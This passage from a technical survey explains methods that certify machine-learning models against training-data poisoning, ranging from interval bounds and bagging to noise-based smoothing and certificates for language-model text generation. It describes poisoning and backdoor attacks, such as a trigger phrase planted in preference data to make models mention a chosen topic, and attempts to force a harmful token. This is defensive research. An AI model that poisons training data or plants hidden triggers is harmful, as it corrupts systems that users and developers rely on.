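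They report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than people normally use. Larger batches help because $n$ poisoned examples then make up a smaller share of each batch. The bounds are looser for wider and deeper networks and for models with many classes. In their test on MNIST with label flips, the method beat randomised smoothing only when few labels were flipped, and it never beat Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models.

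The method looks better for fine-tuning, where training starts from a good model and needs few steps. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish normal from abnormal eye scans, leaving out the rarest condition, drusen. They then fine-tuned its final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. Beyond that, the bound could not rule out that poisoned fine-tuning had left the model less accurate than before. If the attacker could instead shift pixel values by 0.02, the limit was about 500 scans.

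FullCert lets the attacker shift every feature of every training example and of the test input by a small amount. On Two-Moons, an artificial data set with two features, it certified 75% of test inputs against shifts of 0.001. On MNIST's ones and sevens, where guessing would be right about half the time, it certified 60% against shifts of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a shift is about a fortieth of the difference between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file. Pretraining on 100 clean examples raised the certified accuracy because it left fewer steps in which the intervals could widen.

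### Solving one step at a time

The widening in the one-weight example comes from treating $w$ and its gradient as unrelated. In *MIBP-Cert* (2024), Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz avoid this by encoding a whole training step as an optimisation problem, much like the MIQCP for full training runs. For each weight, a solver finds the lowest and highest values that the step can produce. Only these limits carry over to the next step.

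In the example, the second step gives $0.5w + 0.5\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average label. With $w$ between 0.875 and 1.125, the exact limits on the new weight are 1.3125 and 1.6875, which match the weights an attack can produce. Over further steps, the interval's width levels off at 0.5 instead of growing without bound.

Plain intervals can also give loose bounds inside a network, because they ignore how hidden units depend on each other. Lorenz and colleagues work through an example of a small network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 2. Plain intervals put its output between −4 and 2, but the true maximum is 0, because whenever one hidden unit has a high value, so does another with the opposite effect on the output.

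With several weights, the method still loses information between steps, because it limits each weight separately and doesn't track which combinations of weights can occur together. It also has to solve two problems per weight at every step, so training a network with 1,000 weights for 100 steps needs 200,000 solver runs. But it allows more detailed threat models, such as one in which a feature may only increase or examples of one class stay unchanged. Lorenz and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier interval methods for larger shifts.

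*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes interval limits and integer programs as two ends of a range. Polytopes, which are regions bounded by linear inequalities, fall between them and can represent some relations between weights. All of these versions assume that the attacker can't change the data order, the starting weights or settings such as the step size.

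### Voting over random samples

The second approach changes the learner. In bagging, each base classifier trains on a random "bag" of $k$ training examples. Chen and colleagues' certificates start from a fixed collection of bags. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) instead certify the ideal ensemble, which contains every possible bag. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) derives the same guarantee for replaced examples.

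If the attacker replaces $m$ of $n$ examples, the probability that a bag contains at least one of them is

$$\delta = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

All other bags produce the same classifiers as before. So if the winning label gets a share $\theta_a$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $\theta_b$, the attack can lower the first by at most $\delta$ and raise the second by at most $\delta$. The prediction is safe if

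$$\theta_a - \theta_b > 2\delta.$$

With 60,000 training examples, bags of 100, and vote shares of 85% and 10%, $\delta$ must stay below 0.375, and the largest $m$ that satisfies this is 281. Even a unanimous vote would certify only 414 replacements, or 0.7% of the data. Smaller bags allow more replacements but give each classifier less training data.

Nobody can train all $60{,}000^{100}$ possible classifiers, so researchers train a random sample and estimate the vote shares from it. These estimates can be wrong, and Rose and Oprea allow a total failure probability of 0.1% for a whole test set. With 10,000 test inputs and ten classes, each of the 100,000 estimated shares may therefore be wrong with a probability of at most one in 100 million.

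Suppose 10,000 trained classifiers in the example vote 85% to 10%. At this level of confidence, the leading class's true share is at least about 82.9% and the runner-up's is at most about 11.8%, which reduces the certified radius from 281 to about 260. The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample of bags makes at least one certificate in the test set wrong, and it does not depend on the attacker. Training more classifiers narrows the estimates. The guarantee applies to the ideal ensemble's prediction, which a finite sample might still get wrong when the vote is close.

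### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the data many times, trains a classifier on each noisy version and takes a vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues used it to defend against label-flipping attacks by randomly flipping each training label with probability $q$. The attacker's flips then have less effect, because they are hard to distinguish from the noise.

Suppose there are two classes, $q$ is 0.3, and 95% of the noisy training sets lead to the prediction +1. An attacker flips two labels before the noise is added. This changes how likely each noisy version of those two labels is:

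| After the noise, compared with the clean labels | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| One the same | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Neither the same | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The certifier knows that 95% of the votes are for +1 but not which noisy sets they come from. In the worst case, they come from the sets that the attack makes rarest. These are all the sets in the first two rows and a probability of 0.04 from the third. With the attack, the share of votes for +1 would be

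$$0.09 + 0.42 + 0.04 \times \frac{0.49}{0.09} \approx 0.73.$$

This is above one half, so the prediction survives two flips. The same calculation gives 0.60 for three flips, 0.53 for four and 0.43 for five, so the certified radius is four.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used least squares as the classifier so that they did not have to train thousands of models. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so a standard inequality for sums of random variables bounds the vote share with no sampling error. However, sorting already gives the exact radius for least squares without noise.

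### The same votes, a different learner

Both calculations are tight given the votes, because for any attack larger than the certified size, some learner with the same vote shares would change its prediction. For bagging, this is a learner that votes against the original prediction whenever the attacker has altered its bag. Real learners are rarely so fragile, but the certificate can't reflect this because it uses only the votes.

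The certified radius can be far smaller than the true one for a very simple learner. Suppose 36,000 of 60,000 training labels are +1, and each base classifier predicts the most common label in its bag of 101 examples. About 98% of the bags have more +1 labels than −1 labels, so the formula certifies fewer than 400 replacements. But the ensemble predicts +1 as long as more than half of all the training labels are +1. An attacker can flip 5,999 labels without changing the prediction, so for label flips the true radius is about fifteen times the certified one.

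This is a larger version of the problem with Ann's loan application. Training more base classifiers can't close the gap. When the parts are disjoint, EnsembleCert narrows it by measuring how many flips each base classifier withstands.

### Combining samples with noise

Plain bagging relies on the unit-cost assumption even when the attacker can only change a few pixels slightly. Adding noise to the features makes such small changes matter less. Until October 2026, however, each combination of noise and threat model needed its own proof, and some combinations were too complicated for the usual methods. Rose and Oprea give a general procedure.

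The threat model sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far they may move each one's features, how far they may change its label, and how far they may move the test input. The last limit covers backdoor attacks. For each base classifier, the learner draws a random bag of training examples, adds noise to their features and labels, and adds noise to the test input.

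An *f-divergence* measures how different two probability distributions are. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of outcomes,

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i Q_i\, f\!\left(\frac{P_i}{Q_i}\right),$$

provided that no $Q_i$ is zero. Choosing $f(u) = \tfrac12|u-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event.

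Let $\theta$ be the vote shares for the predicted label, the runner-up and all other labels, and let $\zeta$ be the shares after an attack. If no permitted attack can move the distribution of noisy data by more than $\tau_i$, as measured by the divergence $D_{f_i}$, then the vote shares can't move further than that either. The certifier therefore solves

$$\min_{\zeta \ge 0}\; \zeta_a - \zeta_b \quad\text{subject to}\quad \zeta_a+\zeta_b+\zeta_c = 1, \qquad D_{f_i}(\zeta \,\|\, \theta) \le \tau_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

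The prediction is safe if the minimum is positive. Finding the minimum is a convex problem with three unknowns, however large the training set is. The main task is to find valid limits $\tau_i$.

For bags of $k$ examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the features, Rose and Oprea group the bags by the number $s$ of altered examples they contain. If the attacker can move an example by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, a valid limit is

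$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-s} \delta_f\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{\sigma}\right).$$

For total variation, $\delta_f(r)$ is $2\Phi(r/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In this case, the minimum in the program is at least $\theta_a - \theta_b - 2\tau$.

Suppose the attacker alters 1% of the data and each bag contains 100 examples. About 63% of the bags then contain an altered example, so plain bagging can't certify anything. If the attacker can move each example by at most 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\tau$ is about 0.48, and the certificate works if the lead is more than 96 percentage points. Doubling the noise reduces the required lead to 58 points but makes the images harder to classify.

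The number of label flips the program can certify depends on the divergence it uses. In the example with label noise and a 95% vote, it certifies only two flips with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice in statistics, but all four with the family of "hockey-stick" divergences. Rose and Oprea use a theorem by Dvijotham and colleagues, which states that hockey-stick divergences always give the best guarantee obtainable from the vote shares, provided that the limits on the divergences are exact.

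The framework gives the same certificates as several earlier methods:

- Without any noise, it gives Jia, Cao and Gong's guarantee for replaced examples.
- With noise on the labels only and no sampling, it gives the best possible certificate for Rosenfeld and colleagues' threat model, although one then has to estimate the vote shares by training many models.
- With Gaussian noise on the whole training set, it gives the certificate of RAB, an earlier defence against backdoors.
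- With bagging and random flips of features and labels, it gives the certificate of BagFlip. Rose and Oprea note that BagFlip's certificate may be too cautious even given the votes, because its proof allows for a learner that knows which examples were drawn.

The tests of the framework used 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST's ones and sevens, the attacker could move both the test input and the altered training examples by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training set altered, about 260 images, the method's certified accuracy was still over 45%. RAB's certified accuracy fell to zero at smaller percentages because RAB trains every model on all the altered examples.

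The advantage over plain bagging shrinks quickly as the attacker gets stronger. On MNIST, the certified radius was much larger than plain bagging's when the attacker could move each example by a distance of 1, but nearly the same when the distance was 2. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes. When the task was to tell ones from sevens, adding strong noise to both features and labels made it possible to certify some predictions with up to 3.5% of the data altered. With ten classes, the noise damaged the labels too much for the models to learn well.

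### Certifying generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the fifth token is of little use if an attacker can change the first. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) gives the first certificates for this setting. The paper applies Deep Partition Aggregation to the fine-tuning data.

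They certify two properties. *Stability* means that no permitted attack changes the text. *Validity* means that no permitted attack makes the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. A harmful answer can be harder to force than a harmless change of wording. If 20 models cast 12 votes for "Sorry", 6 for "I" and 2 for "Sure", an attacker can bring "I" level with "Sorry" by changing three votes, but must change five to bring "Sure" level.

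The algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, moves votes to the target from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both, and so on until the target catches up. But the printed formula returns the number of votes the target ends up with, not the number it has to gain. In the example, it gives seven instead of five. If 500 models split 300 to 200, changing 50 votes makes a tie, but the formula gives 250. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the certified radii below are too large.

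To generate a sequence, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, vote on the second, and so on. The radius for the whole sequence is the smallest radius of any of its tokens. With fewer changes than that, an attacker can't alter the first token, so every model gets the same text when it votes on the second, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. For validity, the models are given the harmful phrase up to each point and vote on the next token. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest radius here too, which is more cautious than necessary. An attacker must win the vote on every token to produce the whole phrase, so the largest radius would also be a valid bound.

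Waiting for every model at every token is slow. Each model can instead write a phrase of, say, five tokens on its own, and the vote treats each phrase as a single label. For validity, this cuts the number of rounds by a factor of five. But with long phrases, models that agree on the meaning may still use different words and split the vote.

Only the collective certificate, which covers several prompts or several turns of a conversation, needs an integer program. It builds on Chen and colleagues' collective certificates for bagging. The printed program has two mistakes. It maximises the share of prompts that the attacker changes but then treats the result as the share that survive, and it lets the attacker use only the models that already vote for the target. Subtracting the result from one would fix the first mistake, and reversing the condition on the models would fix the second.

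In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a billion-parameter language model to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy trained on 100 of 50,000 examples. The median certified radius was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, and no vote among 500 models could certify more than 250. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

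They also trained ensembles of 20 models on people's preferences between helpful and harmless answers. These are the results for OLMo-1B, the smallest of the three models they tested:

| Certified property | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Average number of stable tokens | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
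| The same, with the collective certificate | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |

With one change, a voting rule that holds a run-off between the top two tokens raised the average number of stable tokens to about eight. The 99.0% in the last row means that nine changes can't force the harmful first token on more than 1% of a batch of prompts at once, but it doesn't guarantee the answer to any particular prompt.

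Real attacks may be much weaker than these certificates assume. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen topic, such as a company, after a trigger phrase. That much poisoning is far beyond any radius that 20 models can certify, but voting still reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the case where the attack worked best.

### The methods compared

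The guarantees marked "certain" in the table hold for fixed random choices in training and ignore rounding errors, which most implementations don't control.

| Method | Permitted attack | Cost | Guarantee | Largest scale shown | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree method | Added examples | One symbolic training run per test input and budget | Certain | 13,007 images of ones and sevens | Merging the results of different questions |
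| Abstract Gradient Training | Bounded changes to $n$ examples, or arbitrary ones with clipping | Under twice normal training with plain intervals | Certain | Fine-tuning image networks | Intervals that widen at every step |
| FullCert | Tiny shifts of all training data and the test input | One training run with intervals | Certain | Images of ones and sevens | Intervals that widen at every step |
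| MIBP-Cert | Bounded shifts and logical rules | Two solver runs per weight and step | Certain | Small networks | Lost relations between weights after each step |
| Label noise | Label flips | Thousands of models, or a formula for least squares | Probable, or certain with the formula | MNIST | Worst learner with the same votes |
| Bagging | Arbitrary replacements | Thousands of models | Probable | CIFAR-10 | One altered example controls a bag |
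| f-divergence framework | Limits on examples, features, labels and test input | 1,000 to 10,000 models | Probable | CIFAR-10 | Worst learner with the same votes, and inexact limits $\tau_i$ |
| Targeted Partition Aggregation | Insertions and deletions | One model per part, all run for every answer | Certain | 500 models with a billion parameters each | Unit-cost assumption |
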